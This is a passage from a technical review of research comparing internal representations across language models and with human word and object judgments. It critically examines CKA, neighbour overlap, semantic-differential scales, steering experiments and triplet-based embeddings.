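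This is the best evidence in the five papers that language models agree on fine distinctions, but some of the agreement may come from words the captions share. Two long captions with many words in common will be close together in almost any language model, and a program that only counted shared words might rank many of the pairs in much the same order. Single words such as *generous* and *thrifty* have no such overlap, so personality words may not reach the 0.95 found for captions. A comparison with untrained models can show whether a high similarity score requires training at all.

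All five papers agree that image and language models share far more neighbours than chance would predict on the original 1,024 pairs, and that the more capable of the language models first tested shared more. They also agree that the match is partial. Huh and colleagues describe the representations as similar but not the same. The later papers find the firmest agreement between models on which items are near each other, while agreement on exact distances is either weaker or unsettled.

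## Sixteen language models on the same reasoning problems

A high similarity score between two trained models is more informative if we know what the same models score before training. Usama and Chang (2026) made this comparison in *Convergence Without Understanding*, as part of a larger study of whether models that represent a reasoning problem similarly also solve it in the same way. They concluded that such models mostly don't.

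Usama and Chang used 16 instruction-tuned models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Most of the results come from the 14 smaller models, which make 91 pairs. They used the other two, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, to check whether the results held at larger scale. Each model answered 800 questions, 200 from each of four benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), ARC-Challenge (science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene). Usama and Chang recorded the hidden states at the last token of each prompt, just before the model begins to answer, and compared them mainly by linear CKA.

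### More alike on the questions they get wrong

Average CKA was 0.897 on the 201 hard questions, which at most four of the 14 models answered correctly, and 0.830 on the 224 easy ones, which at least ten answered correctly. Neighbour overlap was also higher for the hard questions, at 0.645 against 0.584. The gap in CKA stayed about the same when the two largest models were included, and it was larger among four base models without instruction tuning (0.962 against 0.827). If models converge on an accurate picture of the world, one would expect the opposite result, with models most alike on the questions they answer correctly.

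The pattern depends on the benchmark, however.

| Benchmark | CKA on hard questions minus CKA on easy ones |
|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | +0.110 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.084 |
| HellaSwag | +0.007 |
| GSM8K | −0.122 |

These four gaps average only +0.020, compared with +0.067 when all the questions are pooled. Part of the pooled gap may come from the mix of benchmarks. Obvious groups, such as mathematics problems and everyday scenes, raise CKA, so having the benchmarks in different proportions in the hard and easy sets is enough to make their scores differ.

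Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics is an exception because there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work similarly. They acknowledge that they thought of this explanation after seeing the result. For the other benchmarks, they propose that hard questions make a model's attention spread more evenly over the prompt, so every model takes in much the same average. In six models, attention was more diffuse on questions that fewer models answered correctly, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.48. But they measured diffuseness by entropy, which can reach log *n* for a prompt of *n* tokens, so it tends to be higher for long prompts whether or not they are difficult.

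### Early and late layers

For each model, Usama and Chang looked for the first layer at which a probe could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 for the layers before this point and 0.274 for the layers after it. They conclude that models process questions similarly but produce their answers differently. If so, findings about how one model processes its input should apply to other models more often than findings about its later reasoning.

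This drop is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. In another analysis, the same models have a CKA of 0.944 in the middle layers and 0.917 in the deep ones. Usama and Chang don't explain why the later layers score so much lower here. Murphy and Brostow found the opposite trend for directions that promote single words, with more agreement between families in late layers than in the first. All the hidden states in Usama and Chang's comparison come from the end of the prompt, so it doesn't cover the steps a model takes while writing its answer.

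### A probe for correct answers

Usama and Chang then trained a probe on one model's hidden states to predict whether that model would answer correctly, and used it to predict a second model's success from the second model's states. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 55% for probes trained on shuffled labels. But always guessing each model's more common outcome would be right 62.9% of the time, so the probe improves on that by only about three percentage points.

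Even this small gain may have little to do with reasoning. Models tend to fail on the same questions, so a probe could beat the guess by detecting a type of question that is hard for most models. Using one model's probe on another also normally requires a map between the two models' coordinates, and Usama and Chang don't describe one.

To find out whether the models use this information, they removed it. If the columns of *V* are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions the probe relies on, the new hidden state is

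$$h'=h-VV^{\top}h$$

Only 1.5% of answers changed, or about one in a total of 70, but this test used just the five questions that all 14 models had answered correctly. In a second test on the easy questions, eight models changed 3% to 7% of their answers, with an average of 5.5%. Usama and Chang conclude that the models share information about correctness but hardly use it.

A model can answer correctly without using a signal that predicts its success, though. A student's feeling that a question is easy may predict a correct answer, but losing that feeling would not make the answer wrong. The low rates therefore show that few answers depend on the directions removed, not that the models reason differently. Very few directions may have been removed, since a probe for a yes-or-no outcome has a single weight vector. Usama and Chang also report no comparison with removing random directions, so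 even the 5.5% may not be specific to correctness.

### The zero at the embedding layer

At the embedding layer, the average CKA was 0.000. Usama and Chang attribute this to the models' different tokenizers and conclude that similarity arises only in later layers, through learning.

A simpler and more likely explanation is that all 800 prompts end in the same token. Prompts for instruction-tuned models usually end with a fixed marker that opens the model's turn, and a token's embedding doesn't depend on the context. All 800 rows of the table would then be identical, and subtracting the column means would leave only zeros. CKA would be zero divided by zero, which a program may report as 0.

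Usama and Chang don't print their prompts, so this is an inference, but 0.000 is hard to get any other way. If some prompts had ended in a question mark and the rest in a full stop, every model's table would have contained two distinct rows in the same pattern, and CKA would have been exactly 1. The zero is therefore very probably not evidence of whether the models' token embeddings are alike.

### Why untrained models score so high

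The models had an average CKA of 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 after training. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from the architecture all these models share, and that training makes them less alike.

CKA alone can't support this conclusion. By the chance formula in the previous section, two unrelated tables of random numbers with 800 rows and 4,096 columns would score about 0.84. With only about 200 rows, one for each question in the hard or easy set, they would score about 0.95, which is higher than either set scored. The chance level for real hidden states is lower, but nobody can tell how much lower without shuffling the questions. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) found that CKA between image networks and people's brain recordings hardly changed after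 shuffling which recording went with which picture, while a corrected version of CKA fell to zero. Usama and Chang don't report results with shuffled questions or with corrected CKA.

However, chance doesn't explain all of the similarity among the untrained models. Their neighbour overlap was also higher than the trained models', at 0.592 against 0.435, and the chance level is only about 0.006. The untrained models placed many of the same prompts near each other, most likely because they all responded to the same wording.

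A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. In an untrained model, attention spreads almost evenly over the prompt. If all prompts end in the same token, the hidden state there is roughly a constant *c* plus an average of random vectors, one for each token in the prompt *x*:

$$h(x)\approx c+\sum_t p_x(t)\,r_t$$

Here $p_x(t)$ is token *t*'s share of the prompt, and $r_t$ is the model's random vector for that token. These vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, so if each has length 1, then

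$$(h(x)-c)\cdot(h(y)-c)\approx\sum_t p_x(t)\,p_y(t)$$

The right-hand side depends on the tokenizer but not on the random weights, so any untrained model would place prompts with many words in common close together. Questions from one benchmark often share a format and some standard phrases. The similarity comes from the prompts, and the architecture passes it on.

*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (Cui, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the same effect in image networks. On 20 pictures, the first-layer CKA was 0.99 between two networks with randomised weights, but only 0.95 between a trained network and a fine-tuned version of it. The researchers then used regression to remove the part of each network's similarity matrix that the similarity of the raw pictures could predict. This lowered the CKA to 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the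 trained pair, so the trained pair now scored higher.

Wording may also explain why one result seems to conflict with Usama and Chang's. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), Cárdenas Piepereit compared Qwen2-0.5B with FLAN-T5 on pairs of concepts with little wording in common. Neighbour overlap was 0.05–0.06 for untrained models and 0.18–0.30 for trained ones, so by this measure training made the models more alike. CKA suggested the opposite, falling from about 0.81 to below 0.02. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes this reversal to a few activation dimensions with very large values. The study covers only one pair of models, but it shows that untrained models don't always agree more than trained ones.

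The similarity of untrained models can still help predict their similarity after training. Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026), in *To Align or Not To Align*, compared 42 pairs of text-model families and found that neighbour overlap before training correlated at 0.91 with overlap after it. Some effects of architecture may persist through training, or the wording of the test texts may contribute to both scores.

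### Overlapping data and tasks

Released models differ in data, size and design, so comparing them can't easily show what makes them alike. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) instead trained pairs of small networks from scratch in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*. Both networks in a pair had the same architecture, task and amount of data, but they shared anywhere from none to all of their training examples. CKA generally rose with the proportion of shared examples for image classifiers and small GPT-style language models, including on kinds of data that neither network had seen. The trend was less regular for networks that learned to reconstruct images.

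To vary only the task, Li and colleagues gave both networks the same pictures of shapes and digits in different colours. At the lowest level of overlap, one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit. At the middle level, the tasks shared one attribute; for example, one network learned shape and digit while the other learned shape and colour. At the highest level, both learned all three attributes. CKA rose with each level, but the number of categories also rose, from 8 or 10 to 800, and learning finer distinctions might itself make networks more alike.

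Li and colleagues summarise the results with mutual information, which measures how much knowing the degree of overlap reduces uncertainty about CKA. It was 0.360 for data overlap, 0.566 for task overlap and 0.747 when both varied together. These numbers don't establish that tasks matter more than data, because they come from different datasets and networks. They also measure how closely CKA depends on overlap, not how much it rises. When both kinds of overlap increased together, CKA fell for two image datasets on pictures like those used in training. For the language models, a "task" meant a collection of texts, such as Shakespeare or computer code, so the experiment couldn't separate task from data.

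Most large language models are trained on the same task and much of the same data, so we should expect their representations to be somewhat similar. For the same reason, it is less safe to assume that findings carry over to a model trained on very different text.

Models trained on different tasks can represent similar information. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) describes seven models, each trained on a different geometric task about the same cities. The cities' coordinates could eventually be read almost perfectly from the hidden states of six models, but the seventh never learned its task.

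Conversely, models trained on the same data and task can behave differently. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of language models trained from different random seeds. The models became more alike early in training and then diverged. Larger models slowly became more alike again, but smaller ones never did. Agreement was also less reliable for rare words and content words than for frequent words and function words such as "the". Words for personality traits are content words, and many are rare.

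### The same outputs from different representations

Two networks can reach the same outputs in different ways, as quicksort and bubblesort do. For example, here are two possible networks, each with two hidden units, that output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

| Inputs | Hidden state in network A | Hidden state in network B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
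| 0, 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1, 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 |

Network A adds its two hidden numbers, while network B subtracts the second from the first. A gives the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) the same hidden state, while B gives (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same one. The correlation between the two networks' tables of distances is −0.79. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) also discusses a negative correlation for this task, but reports that networks that actually learned it tend to correlate positively. Training evidently produces some solutions more often than others.

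Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved a more general result for linear networks with two layers. Such a network computes $\hat y=W_2W_1x$, with the hidden state $h=W_1x$. As Kornblith and colleagues pointed out for networks in general, one can multiply the hidden states by any invertible matrix *Q* and adjust the next layer, here $W_2$, to keep every output unchanged. But if *H* has one hidden state per column, the table of inner products becomes:

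$$H^{\top}H\;\longrightarrow\;H^{\top}Q^{\top}Q\,H$$

Unless *Q* is a rotation, this can change the table a lot. Braun and colleagues arranged one network's hidden states in the shape of an elephant. Conversely, changing only $W_2$ gives different outputs from identical hidden states. In a nonlinear network that classified handwritten digits, the researchers altered the hidden activations for 1,024 images to form a picture of two elephants, without changing the label the network gave to any training image.

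Ordinary training may avoid most of these strange solutions. Braun and colleagues show that if small random errors affect the weights of a linear network, the expected loss grows with

$$\|W_1X\|_F^2+\|W_2\|_F^2$$

where *X* contains the inputs. All solutions that minimise this quantity have the same similarity matrix, which depends only on the training data. Good performance on new data doesn't impose such a limit, and neither does robustness to noise in the inputs. Many training methods favour small weights, so networks that learn the same task may well end up with similar representations, although they don't have to.

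Usama and Chang write that their experiments show this separation of representation from function to be the norm in language models. The weak probe and the conflicting layer scores don't support so strong a claim. But because such a separation is possible, human-like answers from two models don't prove that their hidden states are arranged alike.

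## Word ratings on scales such as kind to cruel

Unlike a reasoning problem, a rating of how kind or cruel the word *winter* is has no correct answer, so it can only be judged against the ratings people give. Psychologists have collected such ratings since the 1950s, often with the semantic differential. A person sees a word next to a row of seven spaces between two opposite adjectives, such as *kind* and *cruel*, and marks the space that fits best.

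### Evaluation, potency and activity

Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum (1957), in *The Measurement of Meaning*, had 100 students rate 20 concepts, including *sin*, *baby*, *tornado* and *America*, on 50 of these scales. They then correlated every scale with every other and ran a factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying dimensions that could account for many correlated measurements. They could interpret three of the dimensions. Evaluation (good–bad) accounted for 33.8% of the variance, potency (strong–weak) for 7.6% and activity (active–passive) for 6.2%.

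A scale's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor. Kind–cruel has a loading of 0.82 on evaluation, −0.10 on potency and −0.18 on activity, so it largely measures whether people think something is good. If a model's scores correlate with people's ratings of kindness, the model may represent kindness in particular, or it may only separate good things from bad ones.

Evaluation dominates partly because of how the researchers chose the scales. They read 40 nouns to about 200 students, took the adjectives the students gave most often and turned them into pairs of opposites. Nearly half of the 50 most frequent adjectives were clearly evaluative. Osgood and colleagues acknowledged this bias and pointed out that half of the variance remained unexplained. But the same three factors kept appearing when they changed the people, the concepts and the type of judgment. Psychologists who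 study emotion use similar dimensions: valence (pleasant or unpleasant), dominance and arousal. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) relates these to Osgood's.

### Building a direction from antonyms

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for the same structure in token embeddings. Their human data come from a recent survey of 1,750 people, roughly representative of the US population. The survey covered 360 words and 40 scales, with an average of 24 ratings per word on each scale. The researchers dropped 59 words that were not single tokens in the models. They also dropped 12 scales, for instance because the ratings varied too much (liberal–conservative) or there were too few antonyms (deserving–undeserving). That left 301 words and 28 scales.

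For each scale *f*, they chose ten pairs of antonyms and computed a concept direction from the pairs' token embeddings:

$$d_f=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\frac{a_j^+-a_j^-}{\|a_j^+-a_j^-\|}$$

Here $a_j^+$ and $a_j^-$ are the embeddings of the two words in pair *j*, such as *good* and *bad* or *great* and *awful*. Dividing each difference by its length gives all ten pairs equal weight. One pair would not be enough, because two antonyms also differ in ways unrelated to the scale. For example, *kind* can also mean "type", and its token embedding covers both senses. These unrelated differences vary from pair to pair, so they tend to cancel in the average.

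A word's score on the scale is then the cosine between its embedding *w* and the direction:

$$s_f(w)=\frac{w\cdot d_f}{\|w\|\,\|d_f\|}$$

Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, had used the same idea with older word embeddings, placing words along scales such as small to big.

Kozlowski and colleagues mainly studied the Gemma 3 family, in which these scores had correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 with people's ratings, depending on the scale. The scores therefore account for between 9% and about half of the variance in the ratings. The researchers consider this a strong match, partly because ratings of such subjective qualities are noisy.

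Noise in the ratings probably explains little of the gap, though, since averaging over 24 people removes most of it. Even if any two people's ratings correlated at only 0.2, the earlier correction for split halves, extended to 24 people, would give their average a reliability of 0.86, and a perfect model could reach a correlation of 0.93. So most of the gap must arise either because the model's embeddings really differ from people's associations or because ten antonym pairs give only a rough estimate of the direction.

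### Do the scales go together in the same way?

People who call something soft also tend to call it kind. To check whether the model's scores follow the same patterns, Kozlowski and colleagues correlated all 378 pairs of the 28 scales in the survey, did the same with the model's scores, and compared the two sets of correlations. This is RSA with scales instead of words as the items.

For Gemma 3 12B, the two tables correlated at 0.82. To check whether this depended on the particular 301 words, the researchers recomputed the model's table with all the tokens in its vocabulary, and it still correlated with the survey table at 0.73. When they instead used only the cosines between the model's 28 directions, with no rated words, the correlation was 0.76. Many of these cosines were below 0.05, but many others were between 0.1 and 0.3, well above what random directions would give.

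The model's scales were less strongly correlated with one another than people's were. The Pearson correlation of 0.82 doesn't reflect this difference because it ignores the overall size of the entries.

A model that reflected only how evaluative each scale is could also reproduce much of the table. If two scales were related only through evaluation, their correlation would be the product of their loadings on it. Osgood's loadings give 0.88 × 0.82 ≈ 0.72 for good–bad and kind–cruel, and almost exactly zero for kind–cruel and fast–slow. To measure how much the model shares beyond evaluation, one would have to remove evaluation from both tables before comparing them.

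### What the three components contain

Kozlowski and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis on the scores. The first three components explained between 40% and 55% of the variance across the 28 scales in the three Gemma 3 models, and more in the survey. If the scales were completely unrelated, each component would explain 3.6% of the variance, and three would explain 10.7%. Because the analysis picks out the largest components, even random scores for 301 words would put about 17% in the first three, which is still far below the models' figures.

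The table shows what is at the two ends of each component.

| Component | Survey | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | *fraud*, *thief* / *graceful*, *peace* | bad / good (the scale with the highest loading) |
| Second | *lazy*, *soft* / *sword*, *army* | *plain*, *slow*, *base* / *spicy*, *fiery*, *charming* |
| Third | *plain*, *chair*, *box* / *tornado*, *child*, *puppies* | *calm*, *slow* / *rapid*, *danger* |

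The first component is evaluation in both people and models, and the third is roughly activity. The models' second component loads most heavily on blank–colourful and bland–savoury, so the researchers call it "vibrancy" rather than potency.

The survey reproduces Osgood's three dimensions somewhat less cleanly than they write. The scales with the highest loadings on its second component are passive–active and slow–fast, which suggest activity, and only the words at the component's two ends suggest potency. When two components explain similar amounts of variance, a principal component analysis can easily mix them, and may mix them differently in two datasets. A fairer comparison would test whether the three components together span the same space as Osgood's dimensions.

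Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, asked this about hidden states, using 32 scales and four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of one set of components that best match combinations of the other. They report high correlations for all three dimensions, but with only 32 scales, even two unrelated sets of three components would reach roughly 0.4 on the best-matching dimension. When they compared the components one by one, only the first corresponded closely.

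Evaluation also seems to be the most stable dimension across languages. *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis* (2026) fitted directions for valence, arousal and dominance separately in each language, then compared them in a shared multilingual embedding space. Valence was largely the same across languages, while arousal differed more. The comparison can't yet distinguish cultural differences from differences in the embeddings' training texts.

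### Why whitening lowers the match

Some researchers remove the overlap between concept directions so that they can change one attribute without affecting others. One technique is whitening, which rescales the space so that the token vectors have the same variance in every direction. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, whitening replaces each vector *w* by $\Sigma^{-1/2}w$. When Kozlowski and colleagues tried whitening, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about a fifth.

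Whitening changes the antonyms' vectors as well as the word's own, so, leaving aside the adjustment for length, the score becomes

$$(\Sigma^{-1/2}w)\cdot(\Sigma^{-1/2}d_f)=w^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}d_f$$

Whitening divides each component's contribution by its variance. Suppose the kind–cruel direction combines equal parts of a general good–bad component, with a variance of 4 across tokens, and a component specific to kindness, with a variance of 1. The good–bad component accounts for 80% of the variation in the scores before whitening but only 20% afterwards. Since people's ratings of kindness depend mostly on how good or bad a word seems, the whitened scores fit them less well.

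Kozlowski and colleagues explain the drop along these lines and conclude that the overlap between directions is part of what the model has learned about meaning, not noise. But whitening also enlarges directions along which the tokens hardly vary, which may be mostly noise. Rescaling only the few largest components would show which of the two effects matters more.

### Moving a word along one scale

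If the directions for beauty and kindness overlap, moving a word towards *beautiful* should also move it towards *kind*. Kozlowski and colleagues tested this by changing words' token embeddings. For instance, they moved *winter* towards *beautiful* and asked the model whether it associates the word more with *kind* or *cruel*. They measured the probability of each answer for all ten of the scale's antonym pairs, with each pair in both orders.

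The step was 0.35 times the length of the word's vector, and afterwards they restored the vector to its original length. If the word starts at right angles to the beauty direction, this turns it by about 19 degrees. Its score on any other scale *g* then becomes

$$s_g(w')=\frac{s_g(w)+0.35\cos(d_f,d_g)}{\sqrt{1+0.35^2}}$$

If the cosine between the two directions is 0.3, a word that was neutral on *g* moves to about 0.10. That shift follows from geometry alone, so the experiment tests whether the rest of the network responds to it when producing an answer.

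The more closely two scales' directions were aligned, the more moving a word along one changed the model's answers about the other. In the 1B model, answers for the most closely aligned pairs shifted by an average of 10 percentage points. The effect was smaller but still clear in the 12B and 27B models. Pairs with a cosine near zero act as a control, because the word moves just as far but the geometry predicts almost no change on the second scale.

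Kozlowski and Boutyline found the same pattern when they steered hidden states at a middle layer. They changed the hidden states only where the rated word occurs in the prompt, so the change could affect the answer only through that word. The side effects were much smaller in Llama 3.1 70B than in Llama 3.2 3B, but the effect on the steered scale was also about ten times smaller. They conclude that the larger model is harder to steer, rather than that its concepts are more independent. The choice of layer may also have contributed, because they steered the large model halfway through its layers and the small one at about 30%. By the halfway point, later tokens may already have received most of the information they use from the rated word.

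Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that if scales such as kind–cruel and safe–unsafe lie in one small subspace, monitoring them for safety may be easier. But because the scales overlap, steering a model along one will probably shift it along the others too.

### Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5

Researchers have compared the survey's scales with 13 sets of vectors from three model families. Kozlowski and colleagues repeated their analysis of token embeddings on three Llama 3 and three Qwen 2.5 models. They describe the results as similar but moderately weaker, and show them only in charts, without summary figures. The later study by Kozlowski and Boutyline gives some numbers for hidden states.

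| Model | Vectors | Correlation with ratings | Variance of the scores in three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, 12B and 27B | Token embeddings | 0.3 to 0.7 | 40–55% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Token embeddings | Moderately weaker | Similar pattern |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 7B and 72B | Token embeddings | Moderately weaker | Similar pattern |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Hidden states, layer 8 | Above 0.3 to above 0.8 | Over 70% |
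| Llama 3.1 70B | Hidden states, layer 40 | Above 0.3 to above 0.8, slightly lower overall | Over 70% |
| Qwen3 1.7B and 32B | Hidden states | Similar | Similar |

For Llama 3, hidden states seem to match people's ratings better than token embeddings do. Kozlowski and Boutyline averaged each word's hidden states over four prompts, such as a request to define the word or to give associations with it. These states come after the model has begun to process the word's meaning, and the prompts may bring out the kind of associations that the survey measured. The prompts also let them use all 360 words, including those made up of several tokens.

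The weaker match between people's ratings and the embeddings of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 might have to do with untied weights, which the larger models in both families have and Gemma 3 doesn't. Training may constrain untied embeddings less. If so, the embeddings of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which have tied weights, should match people's ratings about as well as Gemma 3's do.

As described earlier, the token embeddings of the 8B and 70B Llama 3 models correlate poorly with those of the smaller Llama 3 models over 20,000 random tokens. Yet all of them show a similar pattern on the human scales. Two models can evidently differ in most of their geometry and still both resemble people on a few broad attributes, perhaps because these attributes account for only a small part of the variation among tokens. Low overall similarity between two models therefore does not rule out carry-over for kindness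 or goodness.

### How much of the likeness is concreteness?

None of Osgood's 50 scales measured whether a word is concrete, like *table*, or abstract, like *justice*, so his analysis could not have found concreteness as a factor. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (Iaia, Choksi and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of the similarity between people's and models' representations comes from concreteness.

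The study used 40 German nouns, which form 9,880 possible triplets. Each of 40 students picked the odd one out in 247 of these, so every triplet had one judge. Each pair of words appears in 38 triplets, one for each third word. The pair's similarity is the share of those triplets in which the judge picked the third word as the odd one out. The same students then rated how concrete each noun is.

Iaia and colleagues took word vectors from two older methods, word2vec and fastText, and token embeddings from German versions of BERT and GPT-2. They used RSA with Spearman correlation to compare each model's distances between words with people's. They also compared all these distances with differences in rated concreteness, using partial correlation to control for word frequency, word length and similarity of spelling.

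| Source of distances | Correlation with people's distances | Partial correlation with concreteness |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 0.53 |
| word2vec | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| fastText | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| BERT large | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| BERT base | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.06 (not significant) |

People sorted the nouns partly by concreteness, though nobody had mentioned concreteness to them. Every model except GPT-2 also did this to some extent.

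Iaia and colleagues then removed concreteness from the word vectors. They used several hundred other words to learn how a vector changes with concreteness, predicted the 40 nouns' vectors from their concreteness, and subtracted the predictions from the actual vectors. The correlation with people fell by 20.6% on average, and by 26% for word2vec. Removing frequency, length or spelling never lowered it by more than 7.6%. Removing valence, arousal or imageability (how easily a word calls up a mental picture) also had less effect than removing concreteness. But imageability and concreteness correlated at 0.93 among these nouns, so the experiment can hardly separate their effects.

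They conclude that people and models converge on concreteness but not on other dimensions. Their results don't support the second claim, because about four fifths of the correlation remained after they removed concreteness. By a rough calculation, if concreteness were all that people and word2vec had in common, their distances would correlate at about 0.53 × 0.29 ≈ 0.15, but the observed correlation was 0.53. Most of the similarity must come from other aspects of meaning that the study didn't test.

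Even one fifth may be too high for words in general. The researchers chose nouns that vary in concreteness but are otherwise similar in meaning, which gives concreteness an unusually large role. Evaluation dominates in the Gemma study because its survey words, which include *thief*, *peace* and *army*, differ greatly in how good or bad they are.

GPT-2's distances followed word length and spelling instead of concreteness. The tokenizer often splits a German noun into several pieces, and Iaia and colleagues averaged the pieces' embeddings. This average may reflect a word's spelling more than its meaning, since the model combines the pieces into a word only in later layers. However, they averaged BERT's embeddings in the same way, and BERT still showed some effect of concreteness. They also mention an earlier study by Bruera and colleagues that found concreteness in an Italian GPT-2, using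 hidden states from whole sentences. GPT-2 may therefore be an exception only in its token embeddings, and a study of these alone would have missed a similarity to people that appears in later layers.

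## Judgments of which objects are alike

Triplet tasks let researchers work out afterwards which attributes account for the choices, whereas rating scales limit a comparison to attributes chosen in advance. Researchers can also use one set of human data to compare dozens of models.

### From choices to dimensions

The human data in the two largest studies are the 4.7 million choices over the 1,854 THINGS objects described earlier. The usual way to turn them into vectors is sparse positive similarity embedding, or SPoSE. It gives each object *i* a vector $x_i$ with no negative entries, and treats the inner product of two vectors as the similarity of the two objects. The probability that somebody picks *k* as the odd one out is the probability that *i* and *j* seem the most similar pair:

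$$P(k\text{ is odd})=\frac{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i\cdot x_j}+e^{x_i\cdot x_k}+e^{x_j\cdot x_k}}$$

Suppose the inner product is 2 for lion and owl, 0.5 for owl and taxi, and 0.3 for lion and taxi. People should then pick the taxi 71% of the time, the lion 16% and the owl 13%. The fitting procedure looks for the vectors that make the observed choices *t* most probable, with a penalty on the total of all entries:

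$$\min_{x\ge 0}\; -\sum_{t}\log P(\text{choice}_t)+\lambda\sum_{i,m}x_{im}$$

The penalty pushes most entries to zero, so each object ends up scoring on only a few dimensions.

Inner products stay the same under rotation, so the choices alone don't determine the axes. The two extra requirements largely determine them, because most rotations would make some entries negative or fill in the zeros. Researchers can therefore compare dimensions one by one between people and a model, which they can't do with the raw coordinates of hidden states. The human embedding has 66 dimensions, and most are easy to name, with examples including food, animals, tools and the colour red.

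### Two models and the human dimensions

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave the same 4.7 million triplets to two models that newer ones have long since replaced. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo received the name and a short definition of each object, while Google's Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs, as the human participants had. The researchers fitted a SPoSE embedding to each model's answers. Predictions stopped improving at about 60 dimensions, but the researchers kept 66 to match the human embedding, so the equal number of dimensions was their choice and not a finding.

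| | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own choices predicted by the embedding | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Ceiling set by inconsistent answers | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Share of the ceiling reached | 87.1% | 85.9% | 95.4% |
| Dimensions that match a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | – |
| Objects assigned to the right category | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |

The 87.1% means that GPT-3.5's embedding predicts GPT-3.5's own choices nearly as well as the inconsistency of those choices allows. The first three rows do not measure similarity to people. Only the last column concerns human choices, and its embedding also comes from human data. The shares overstate how well the embeddings predict choices, because random guessing gets a third of triplets right, which is already 51% of GPT-3.5's ceiling. After subtracting chance from both the accuracy and the ceiling, the shares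 are about 74% for both models and 91% for people.

The models' ceilings are also oddly low. Du and colleagues estimated them by repeating 1,000 triplets 14 to 25 times, at a setting that makes a model almost always give its most probable answer. They describe using the same prompt each time, so it is unclear why the answers varied so much.

The matching dimensions are the main evidence of likeness. A model's dimension counts as a match if it correlates above 0.4 with some human dimension across the 1,854 objects. With that many objects, such a correlation is far beyond chance, but two dimensions that correlate at 0.4 share only 16% of their variance. Under a looser threshold of 0.2, people and both models have 38 dimensions in common. As a control, the researchers ran the procedure on random vectors and got dimensions that nobody could interpret, so SPoSE doesn't produce sensible dimensions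 from any input.

All three embeddings have dimensions for animals, food, vehicles and electronics. The models tend to divide objects more finely than people do, with separate dimensions for vegetables, livestock or headwear. The human embedding has dimensions for tubular shapes and for the colours red, white and black that GPT-3.5's lacks. Some of this difference comes from the input, since dictionary definitions rarely mention an object's colour. When Du and colleagues built an embedding from Llama 3.1's vectors for descriptions of the photographs, instead of definitions, it included some dimensions for colour and spatial layout. But Gemini received the photographs themselves and still had no separate dimensions for red or black.

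People's choices also depend on more attributes at once than the models' do. To keep 95–99% of an embedding's predictive performance, the researchers needed 7 to 13 dimensions per object for people, but 3 to 8 for GPT-3.5 and 2 to 10 for Gemini.

### Answers compared with vectors

Du and colleagues could check how well a model's answers reflect its vectors in two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2-VL 7B (which also accepts images). They asked each model about every triplet among 48 objects, and built one similarity matrix from its answers and another from the cosines between its vectors. The table gives the correlations between the two matrices.

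| Model | Answers and people | Vectors and people | Answers and vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

The Qwen2-VL row is a poor test of the language model because its vectors come from the part of the network that processes images, before the language model processes them. For Llama, the researchers averaged the hidden states of the last layer, and a middle layer might have matched people better.

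Even so, the answers and vectors in the Llama row each seem to contain some human-like structure that the other lacks. They resemble people's judgments about equally, but they don't resemble each other much more than that. By a rough calculation from the three correlations, the best weighted combination of the two matrices would correlate with people's at about 0.57, higher than either alone. A likeness found in a model's answers is only moderate evidence of a likeness in its hidden states.

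### Comparison with the brain

Du and colleagues also compared the embeddings with fMRI recordings of four people looking at photographs of everyday scenes. Because nobody had made triplet judgments about these photographs, the researchers learned a mapping from the features of CLIP, the network trained on images with captions, to each of the 66 dimensions, and used it to predict the dimensions for the scenes.

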